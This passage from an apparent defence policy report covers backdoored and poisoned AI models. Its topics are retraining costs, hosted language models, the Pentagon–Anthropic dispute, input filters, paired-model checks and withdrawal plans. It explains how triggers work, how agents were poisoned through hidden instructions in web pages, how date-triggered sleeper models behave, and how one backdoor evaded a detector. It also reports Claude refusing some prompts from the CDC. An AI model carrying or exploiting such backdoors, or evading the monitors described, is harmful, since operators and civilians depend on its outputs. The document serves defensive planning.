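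For the vehicle classifier, partition voting works best against someone who can add or alter only a few images, such as one member of a collection team. It gives no useful guarantee against a vendor that supplied most of the data.

### What retraining costs

Computing is a small part of the cost of retraining an image classifier. Wang and Feizi trained a standard ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights, in 3.4 hours on one workstation graphics card. They made 20 passes over 1.28 million images of 64 by 64 pixels. The vehicle dataset has about one-sixth as many images, but each image, at 224 by 224 pixels, would be about 12 times as large. If training time grows in proportion to the total number of pixels, the same card would need about 6.5 hours. Ten runs to adjust the settings would take less than three days.

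Labelling takes much longer. At ten seconds an image, relabelling all 200,000 would take about 14 working weeks of one person's time, and twice that if the government wants two independent labels for each. Høyheim and colleagues point out that deleting every suspicious example, which is quicker, can lose valuable data and make the model less general.

Training a large language model takes far more computing. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments had 13 billion weights and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training needs six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or about 2 × 10^22 operations for this model. Twenty passes over the vehicle images need roughly 10^17, so the language model needs about 200,000 times as much arithmetic. At the speed used in the vehicle estimate, one card would take about 150 years. Larger machines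 are much faster, but many commercial models have far more than 13 billion weights. Even TrojAI's test team fine-tuned existing language models because training them from scratch needed too much computing.

Most defence ministries will therefore have to accept somebody else's base model for language tasks. They can still choose one with good records and fine-tune it themselves on screened data. This removes the contractor's fine-tuning as a source of backdoors, but the publisher's training could still introduce them.

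Retraining can also reduce accuracy. Suppose the government's own vehicle classifier makes errors on 6% of images, while the delivered one makes errors on 3%. If the delivered model has a backdoor and the adversary puts the trigger on half of the inputs, its error rate rises by 46 percentage points, to about 49%. Using the government's model adds three points of error for certain but avoids a possible increase of 46, so it has the lower expected error rate if the chance of such an attack is above 3/46, or about 6.5%. The earlier scanner alarm example put the chance of a backdoor at 8.3%, which would justify retraining if the adversary was almost certain to use it. A lower chance may also be enough, because errors that happen all at once during an attack do more harm than the same number spread over a year.

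### New risks inside the government

Bringing the work in-house removes some people from the supply chain and adds others. Reese and colleagues warn that insiders with legitimate access can more easily insert triggers, poison datasets or steal weights. Government engineers who retrain a model have the same opportunities the contractor's engineers had. The programme should give different people control of the data, the training code and the final weights, require a second person to approve changes to the data and code, and keep the signed records it would demand from a supplier.

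Adversaries can also poison data that a government collects itself. An army that films enemy vehicles, for example, cannot control what the enemy paints on them. Boisvert and colleagues demonstrated a similar attack on agents that collected their own training data. They hid instructions in web pages and tool outputs, and the agents followed them and recorded the malicious actions as training examples. Models trained on those records then carried out the attack more than 90% of the time in both settings. The best filter caught 69% of the poisoned examples in the web data but missed about 370, and 225 had been enough for an attack to begin working. Footage from places that an adversary controls therefore needs as much screening as footage from a vendor.

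Retraining also requires skilled staff, because a poorly trained replacement might make more ordinary errors than the supplier's model and learn more natural trojans. A programme office with one classifier probably cannot keep a full team busy, so a central group that serves many programmes seems more practical. Reese and colleagues recommend a dedicated red team or certification body to test models before critical use. That body should be separate from the group that trains the models, so that the government's trainers do not evaluate their own work.

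Some defence organisations already do parts of this work. Two US defence research bodies developed the MSTAR radar collection, so at least some military training data began under government control. Høyheim and colleagues showed that a defence research establishment can repair a small model of its own, but taking over a supplier's product is much harder.

Retraining produces a new model, so the government has to repeat the acceptance tests and scans, including the tests on the version converted for the drone. Testers need images that the government's engineers have not used to train or adjust the model, which is harder to ensure when both groups work in the same building. Testers should also run the old and new models on the same footage. If their outputs differ for a marked vehicle, the mark's effect on both models is worth investigating.

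The contractor may refuse to honour a warranty on weights that somebody else has changed. The government should therefore keep an untouched copy of the delivered model with its hash, and settle in the contract who is responsible for faults after retraining. If a backdoor is found in the retrained model, investigators can run the same trigger on the original to see whether the backdoor was there at delivery.

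## Hosted models whose weights the government does not hold

A military that buys access to a commercial language model usually sends it text and gets text back. If it receives neither the weights nor the training data, it cannot scan the model, retrain it or trace where a trigger entered. The supplier may also be able to replace the model after the government has accepted it.

### What a buyer can still check

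Suppose a headquarters buys access to a language model that summarises captured documents.

| Check | With query access only |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary documents | Possible |
| Trying suspected triggers | Possible, but only for triggers somebody thinks of |
| Supplier's statements about data, staff and security | Possible, but the buyer cannot confirm most of them |
| Outside audit | Possible if the supplier lets an auditor see the weights and records |
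| Version control | Possible, but largely on the supplier's word |
| Weight analysis, trigger inversion and most activation probes | Lost |
| Checking the architecture or training data | Lost |
| Pruning the model or training a replacement from its data | Lost |

If the model summarises 1,000 documents without a serious error, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that its rate of serious errors on similar documents is below about 0.3%. But the cryptographic proofs show that testers cannot rule out some backdoors with any feasible number of queries. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so testers should try each suspected trigger repeatedly. If a trigger works on one attempt in ten, they need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work.

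The supplier should state, among other things, who can change the weights and whether the model builds on someone else's model. A false statement may give the government a legal claim. However, commercial language models learn partly from public data, as ExecutiveGov notes, so an honest supplier may not know that its model contains a trigger.

An outside audit is probably the most useful of the remaining checks. An independent firm can examine the weights and training records at the supplier's offices under a duty of secrecy, and can run some of the checks that the government cannot run without the weights. The findings apply only to the file the firm examined, so the auditor should record that file's hash, and the supplier should have to show that the government is using the same file.

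### When the accepted version changes

A supplier that runs the model on its own servers can replace the weights overnight without changing the product's name. It can also change the instructions added before each user's text, the filters that block some answers, or how the weights are compressed. An acceptance test in January may therefore reveal little about the service a headquarters uses in June.

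Even two versions sold at the same time can behave differently. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) attributes the refusals to the agency's use of this version instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

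Some hosting arrangements prevent the vendor from silently changing a model. According to the same order, Anthropic gives Claude Gov to the Defense Department or a prime contractor and cannot then view the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model. Before the department approves each new model, it and outside cloud providers test the model with prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of baseline models and people. This account comes from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut.

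When the supplier can change a service, the contract should require version pinning, in which the supplier keeps a named version running unchanged for an agreed period. The pin should cover the standing instructions, filters and compression as well as the weights. The government also needs notice of any replacement, perhaps 60 days, and the right to stay on the old version until it has tested the new one. Pinning has drawbacks, since the old version may lack security fixes and the supplier will eventually want to retire it.

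The headquarters can partly check that the service still runs the pinned version by regularly sending it the same private set of prompts. Suppose the accepted version answered 950 of 1,000 prompts correctly and today's service answers 930. The totals alone are weak evidence of a change. But if 30 answers went from right to wrong and only ten went from wrong to right, chance would produce a split that uneven in only about one in 450 comparisons. The prompts should detect a general change in the model, but they would probably miss a new backdoor trigger.

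Repeat testing also needs staff. If three suppliers each release a new version every two months and a full test takes three weeks, the tests take 54 weeks of work a year, more than one team can do. A report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, suggests that the Pentagon may struggle to staff this work. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which oversees policy and is not a test team, had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest.

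The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, which may partly explain the uncertainty.

### GenAI.mil

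The Pentagon's main platform for commercial language models is GenAI.mil. The Pentagon announced it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as the first model, according to *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary by Savage Minds. On 31 August 2026, officials announced the addition of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The platform is open to about three million military and civilian workers (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). In September, a senior official said it had drawn more than two million users in one week (Graham 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

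A Pentagon task force builds tools for military units on GenAI.mil and other platforms, and some do much more than draft emails. The task force's leader said that one tool, built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

If two million users each send ten prompts a week and one prompt in a million contains a trigger by chance, users will encounter it about 20 times a week. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Users would therefore probably encounter the trigger before testers did, though they might mistake the result for an ordinary error. An update to a shared model would also reach all its users at about the same time.

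### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the question of what a supplier could do to its own model reached the courts through a dispute that began over contract terms. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

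On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The department formally designated it one in early March under two laws.

The government warned in a March court filing that Anthropic could disable its technology or alter Claude's behaviour before or during operations if it felt that its "red lines" on military use were being crossed, according to an AFP report in Dawn. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said that policy preferences built into a model could leave troops with ineffective weapons, as Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* reports. The government also cited the refused CDC prompts and a comment by an Anthropic executive that, in Michael's account,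 questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The America First Policy Institute argued in its brief for the government that a supplier's power to alter or withhold critical technology can be a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage, according to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*.

Anthropic called the designation legally unjustified and said it was retaliation for refusing to remove safeguards. It argued that it had stated its two restrictions openly, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that it could not access a model once it was deployed. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and its chief executive had told the department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. Microsoft, which uses Claude and supplies the military, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

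According to the district court, the government's lawyers stopped relying during the case on the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that it might supply a new version of its model that was already "poisoned".

The two laws led to different results.

| | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
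|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive required? | Yes | No |
| Retaliation | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic's speech | The department acted because of a contract term, not speech |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the government, by two votes to one |

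The appeals court held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks could count as manipulating it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but found the Pentagon's fears reasonable, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law covered only subversive or deceptive manipulation.

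The department can therefore continue to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and bar contractors from using them on its contracts. The appeals ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, and the designation under § 3252 remains blocked. Contractors have to act only when a contracting officer directs them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

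Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

The district court's order and these legal and press accounts report no allegation that Claude contained an implanted trigger. A Pentagon memo warned that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors", but the court found no articulable basis to believe that Anthropic had tried to interfere with operations or planned to. The court used "backdoor access" to mean a way to reach a model after deployment, not behaviour implanted in training.

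### The supplier as a possible attacker

The possibility the government raised applies to every supplier, because any company that trains a model can implant a trigger before delivery, and an acceptance test based on queries cannot rule this out. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the department replaces Claude with Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok, it will depend on another company that could implant a trigger too.

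The district court noted that the government's record did not explain why pre-deployment testing would miss drift or hidden biases. Testing should work well for faults that affect ordinary prompts. It also works for open restrictions such as refusals, because testers can try the tasks the military needs. But it can miss a hidden trigger, because testers don't know which prompt to try.

A supplier without access to a deployed model cannot send it a shutdown command or change its weights, but any behaviour already in the model remains. A model whose weights never change can still start to misbehave on a chosen date if its input includes the date, just as the *Sleeper Agents* models responded to the year in the prompt.

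None of this is evidence that a particular supplier has implanted a trigger. A supplier has a strong commercial reason not to, since discovery could destroy its business, but an employee acting alone or an intruder may not. A buyer has to judge the supplier's motives, its control over its staff and the quality of its records, because the buyer cannot tell from the model's answers whether it has a trigger. Whether a public disagreement over permitted uses should count against a supplier is partly a political judgement.

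### Where the model runs

A buyer can reduce its dependence on the supplier by changing where the model runs and who may examine it.

| Arrangement | What an evaluator can verify | What remains unverified | Cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers | Answers to chosen prompts | The weights, the training and whether the version has changed | Usually none, since new models arrive first |
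| Government-controlled machines, no right to inspect | Answers, and that the file has not changed | What the weights contain, and the training | New versions arrive later, and large models need expensive machines |
| Sealed weights with supervised inspection | The same, plus the results of agreed scans | Anything outside the agreed tools, and usually the training data | The same delays, and some extra computing |
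| Open-weight model on government machines | The file, the architecture and the results of any scan | Usually the training data and the publisher's honesty | Often weaker than the best closed models |

Running the model on government-controlled machines solves most of the update problem, because the government decides when to load a new file. But if the contract forbids inspection, evaluators can still judge the model only by its answers.

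With sealed weights, the supplier delivers an encrypted file that runs only inside protected hardware. Evaluators run agreed scanners under supervision but cannot copy the weights. Attestation can then show that the model in service is the file they scanned. A supplier may refuse this arrangement because its weights are among its most valuable assets, or because it distrusts the hardware. Evaluators need to choose some of the scanners themselves, since a supplier that knows every scan in advance can prepare for it.

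Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the government can keep one version indefinitely, scan it with any tool and fine-tune it on its own data. The publisher could still have implanted a backdoor, and scanners remain unreliable for the largest language models. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and US law already bars defence contractors from using DeepSeek's models in contract work.

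How much capability the headquarters loses by choosing an open-weight model depends on the task, so it should compare the models on its own documents. If a closed model summarises 94% of them correctly and an open-weight model 91%, being able to inspect the weights may justify losing three percentage points of accuracy. If the gap is 20 points, the open-weight model's ordinary errors may do more harm than a backdoor that the closed model probably doesn't have. The headquarters could then use the closed model on government-controlled machines and ask for an outside audit.

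## Limiting the damage from a trigger that remains

A backdoor may survive record checks, scans and retraining, so a programme office should plan for a trigger that works in the field. The office can filter the model's inputs, check its answers against an independent source, limit the consequences of a wrong answer, and prepare to withdraw the model quickly.

### Filtering the inputs

Reese and colleagues describe sample rejection, which means refusing an input that seems to contain a trigger, and input purification, which means altering inputs in the hope of destroying any trigger.

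Two rejection tools from the TrojAI programme, DUBIOUS and DBMAP, make small changes to ordinary images and record how the model's scores respond. Once the model is in use, they measure the same responses for each new image and reject it if they differ too much from the recorded ones. The tools work with any type of model or data, but they are more accurate when their developers assume a particular kind of trigger, and a buyer rarely knows which kind to assume.

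PSMA, whose rejection version let about 20% of attacks through, compares each input with a set of reference images. Its decisions were 81% accurate with one reference image and 90% accurate with 300. At 90% accuracy, a unit that classifies 10,000 vehicles a day would reject about 1,000 ordinary images a day if the mistakes fell equally on ordinary and triggered images. Somebody has to look at the rejected images, because if the software simply discards them, a tank with a trigger disappears from the operator's screen, which is what the adversary wanted.

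The reference images need protection too. In a separate test of the version that corrects activations, attacks succeeded 18% of the time with suitable reference images, 29% with images from another domain, and 26% when five of the 300 reference images were poisoned.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that needs no reference images. The filter divides an image into 256 squares and covers them one by one in random order, while recording the network's internal summary of the image. For an ordinary image the summary changes gradually, but for a triggered one it stays almost constant and then jumps when the trigger stops working. A stricter threshold catches more triggers but raises more false alarms. The method uses the first three-quarters of the sequence, or about 192 versions of each image, so a drone processor that handles 30 images a second would need more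 than six seconds to check one image. The filter therefore suits a ground station better.

Purification can be as simple as blurring the image or removing its finest detail, because many triggers are sharp, small-scale patterns. Reese and colleagues give no success rate for either treatment. In the vehicle classifier's images, a metre-wide mark is about ten pixels across, and enough blurring to erase it would also erase much of the tank. Purification also doesn't alert operators that they have been attacked. Comparing the model's answers before and after the treatment would at least show which images it classified differently.

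False-alarm rates measured in a laboratory may not hold in the field. *IDEA* (2026), a detector for AI agents that operate software through its screen, lets the user set a target false-alarm rate, such as 1%, but guarantees it only while new inputs resemble those used to set the threshold. The rate stayed at or below the target under six changes that the researchers tried, though they don't claim that this is guaranteed. A unit that moves from desert to snow should measure its filter's false-alarm rate again.

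### Checking one model against another

Suppose the programme office buys a second vehicle classifier from another supplier. It has no backdoor, and it makes errors on 3% of images, independently of the first. The software sends an image to a person whenever the two models disagree about whether a vehicle is military. When a trigger makes the first model label tanks as civilian, the second still labels about 97% of them as military, so those images go to a person.

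Ordinary errors also cause disagreements between the two models. If each model independently misclassifies 3% of images without the trigger, exactly one will be wrong on about 6% of them (2 × 0.03 × 0.97). A unit that classifies 10,000 vehicles a day would have to review about 580 of them, which takes a little over three hours at 20 seconds each. A trained person can usually settle a disagreement quickly by looking at the picture.

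The check fails if both models have the same backdoor. If the trigger has an independent 95% chance of working on each model, they disagree on only 9.5% of triggered images and are both wrong on about 90%. Two competing suppliers could produce such a pair by adapting the same public base model or buying images from the same vendor. *The Ripple Effect* (2025) tested text classifiers adapted from backdoored base models. In some tests with 14 classes, the classifier put nearly every text containing the trigger word in one class but spread texts without it fairly evenly across the classes. Two models adapted for different tasks might therefore give different wrong answers, but neither would be a reliable check on the other.

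Ordinary errors overlap as well. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several types of model on the same small image collection. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common design for images, correlated strongly with each other but only weakly with those of other designs. The researchers did not tune the models for accuracy, so the overlap between two good vehicle classifiers could be quite different.

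Buying models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

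The government can measure this overlap on labelled test images before it relies on a pair of models. If each model is wrong on 3% of images, independent errors should produce disagreements on about 6%. A lower rate is a sign of shared faults. If the models disagreed on only 3% of images, both would be wrong on the same 1.5%, about 17 times the rate expected by chance.

This measurement cannot reveal a shared trigger that the test images don't contain, so the office also has to compare the base models' hashes and trace both suppliers' data. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends diversity through separate teams, designs or training data. Of these, different designs protect least against backdoors, because two models with different designs can learn the same trigger from the same poisoned images.

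*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives limits for any system that combines several detectors. No voting rule can correct an error that all the models make. Adding a model makes such errors rarer but also makes unanimous correct answers rarer. Going from two independent vehicle classifiers to three would raise ordinary disagreements from about 6% to about 9%.

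The rule for combining the two models' outputs should depend on which mistake is worse, and the same two models can be used with different rules for different decisions. If the software flags a vehicle as possibly military when either model does, an adversary has to fool both to hide a tank. If a strike requires both models to label the vehicle as military, an adversary has to fool both to provoke an attack on a civilian truck.

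### Comparing language models

A simple comparison of answers does not work for the headquarters' language model, because two good summaries of a captured document can differ in every sentence. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two models token by token. Many services already have a small model propose the next few tokens and a large one accept or reject them, because this is faster. When a trigger takes effect, the large model usually rejects more proposals than normal, and counting the rejections takes almost no extra computation.

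When the method caught 95% of triggered queries on four types of backdoor, it also wrongly flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of ordinary queries. Of four kinds of ordinary work, summarising was the hardest, with a ROC-AUC of 0.87. The method's ROC-AUC was only 0.57 on a backdoor that steered conversations towards a brand, because the biased answers closely resembled normal ones.

Wen and colleagues argue that an attacker who suppresses the signal must also weaken the backdoor. Their results mostly support this, but one backdoor trained to avoid the detector still worked 92% of the time, and the detector scored 0.56 on it, little better than guessing. The claim that no attack combined high success with low detectability therefore seems too strong.

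If the small model has the same backdoor, the two models agree unusually often, so the alarm should respond to high agreement as well as low. Wen and colleagues advise keeping the small model fixed when the large one changes and treating an alarm as a reason to investigate the query. The headquarters can follow this advice only if it runs the service itself or the supplier shares the counts.

### Using a different sensor

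A classifier for thermal images is less likely than one for video to respond to a painted trigger, because the paint may barely show in thermal images. The two classifiers should stay separate. If a single network receives both kinds of image and gives one answer, a backdoor in it can override the thermal evidence whenever the painted mark appears in the video.

However, a tarpaulin can change both images, and the thermal classifier may come from the same base model as the other classifier. A report from troops who can see the vehicle doesn't depend on either model, but commanders will often have to decide without such a report.

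### What the model may decide alone

The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* argues against blindly trusting perception models' outputs in safety-critical decisions. The National Academies describe a common safeguard, a watchdog that compares a system's output with preset limits and takes control if the output crosses them. A watchdog can catch a drone starting to leave its permitted area, but not a wrong label, because a label such as "civilian truck" is always a permitted output.

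The limits therefore have to apply to what happens after the classifier labels a vehicle. The classifier should not be able to authorise an attack. Software that removes every "civilian" vehicle from the operator's list is also a risk, and one that is easier to overlook. If a trigger hides a column of ten tanks this way, staff who review a random 5% of the removed vehicles have a 40% chance of seeing at least one of the tanks. Reviewing 20% raises the chance to 89%. The office could concentrate these reviews on roads and areas where a missed column would matter most.

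Reviewers should judge the picture before they see the model's label, since the label might influence them. The National Academies found that it was not well understood how attacks on AI affect the people working with it, so adding a human reviewer does not guarantee safety.

### Looking for clusters of failures

A trigger can produce several similar failures close together because every copy of the model has the same fault. Suppose reviewers find that the classifier mislabelled five of 20 military vehicles on one road. With a 3% error rate and independent errors, chance would produce five or more errors in only about one such group in 3,900. Software that checks 1,000 groups a day would still raise a false alarm by chance about every four days. Fog or an unfamiliar type of vehicle can also cause clusters of errors.

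This method works only if somebody knows the correct labels. Disagreements with a second model are available sooner, so the software should group these by place, time and visible features. The number of queries it averages over also matters. Wen and colleagues found that averaging over 100 or 200 queries could completely hide a single triggered one, while a longer average helped detect a trigger that appeared rarely but repeatedly. They recommend running windows of several lengths at once, including one that checks each query alone.

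The National Academies recommend simulating a backdoor to test whether the monitor detects it. Staff could use one of the backdoored copies made for testing scanners, run it in isolation from operations on stored footage of marked vehicles, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

### Why field evidence arrives late

An adversary has more to gain by saving its trigger for one decisive operation than by using it every week, which would give investigators many chances to find it.

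Suppose an official estimates a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor, and a 90% chance that an adversary with a backdoor would leave it unused for the first two years. Two years without an incident would then lower the estimated chance of a backdoor only to about 0.9%. A good service record is therefore a poor reason to relax the limits on what the model may decide, even though it is strong evidence that ordinary errors are rare.

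### What to prepare beforehand

The programme office should keep an earlier version of the model that it has tested on the field hardware. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) describes managing an update by putting the system in a safe state during the change or by running a live channel with a backup. Either method could also help when the office withdraws a model. An earlier version is a good replacement if the backdoor arrived in an update, but it may have the same backdoor if the backdoor came from the base model. The office therefore also needs a fallback that doesn't derive from that base model, or a practised way of working without a classifier.

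Investigators need the exact image that the network received, the scores it produced, the time and place, and the model file's hash. An uncompressed image of 224 by 224 pixels takes about 150 kilobytes, so 10,000 images a day for a year would fit in about 550 gigabytes. Once investigators confirm a trigger, they can search the saved images for earlier appearances, including any rehearsals by the attacker.

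To withdraw all copies, the office needs a current list of every machine and the version it runs. A drone that is out of contact cannot receive a withdrawal order, so its copy could be set to stop working unless somebody renews it every few days. However, an intruder who controlled the renewals could disable the whole fleet. Two people should have to approve a withdrawal order, and crews should rehearse carrying it out.

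An adversary might also fake a backdoor attack, for instance by painting odd marks on vehicles, to make an army abandon a reliable classifier. An officer named in advance could first order units in the affected area to stop relying on "civilian" labels, then withdraw the model if tests confirm that it has a trigger.

Staff can run those tests quickly with the stored images. The table shows typical results, though an adversary could use a trigger and jamming together.

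| Test | Ordinary error | Jamming of the video link | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the video | Vehicle often blurred, dark or partly hidden | Missing, frozen or noisy frames | Vehicle may be perfectly clear |
| Run a clean second model | Sometimes wrong too | Often wrong too | Usually right |
| Cover the suspected mark in the image | Usually no change | Usually no change | Label usually becomes correct |
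| Add the mark to images of other tanks | Little effect | Little effect | Many get the same wrong label |

Staff should also run the stored image through the accepted model file on a trusted machine. If that machine gives the correct label, the fault probably lies in the field computer or the copy of the model it was running. In that case, staff should preserve the field computer's memory before anyone restarts it.
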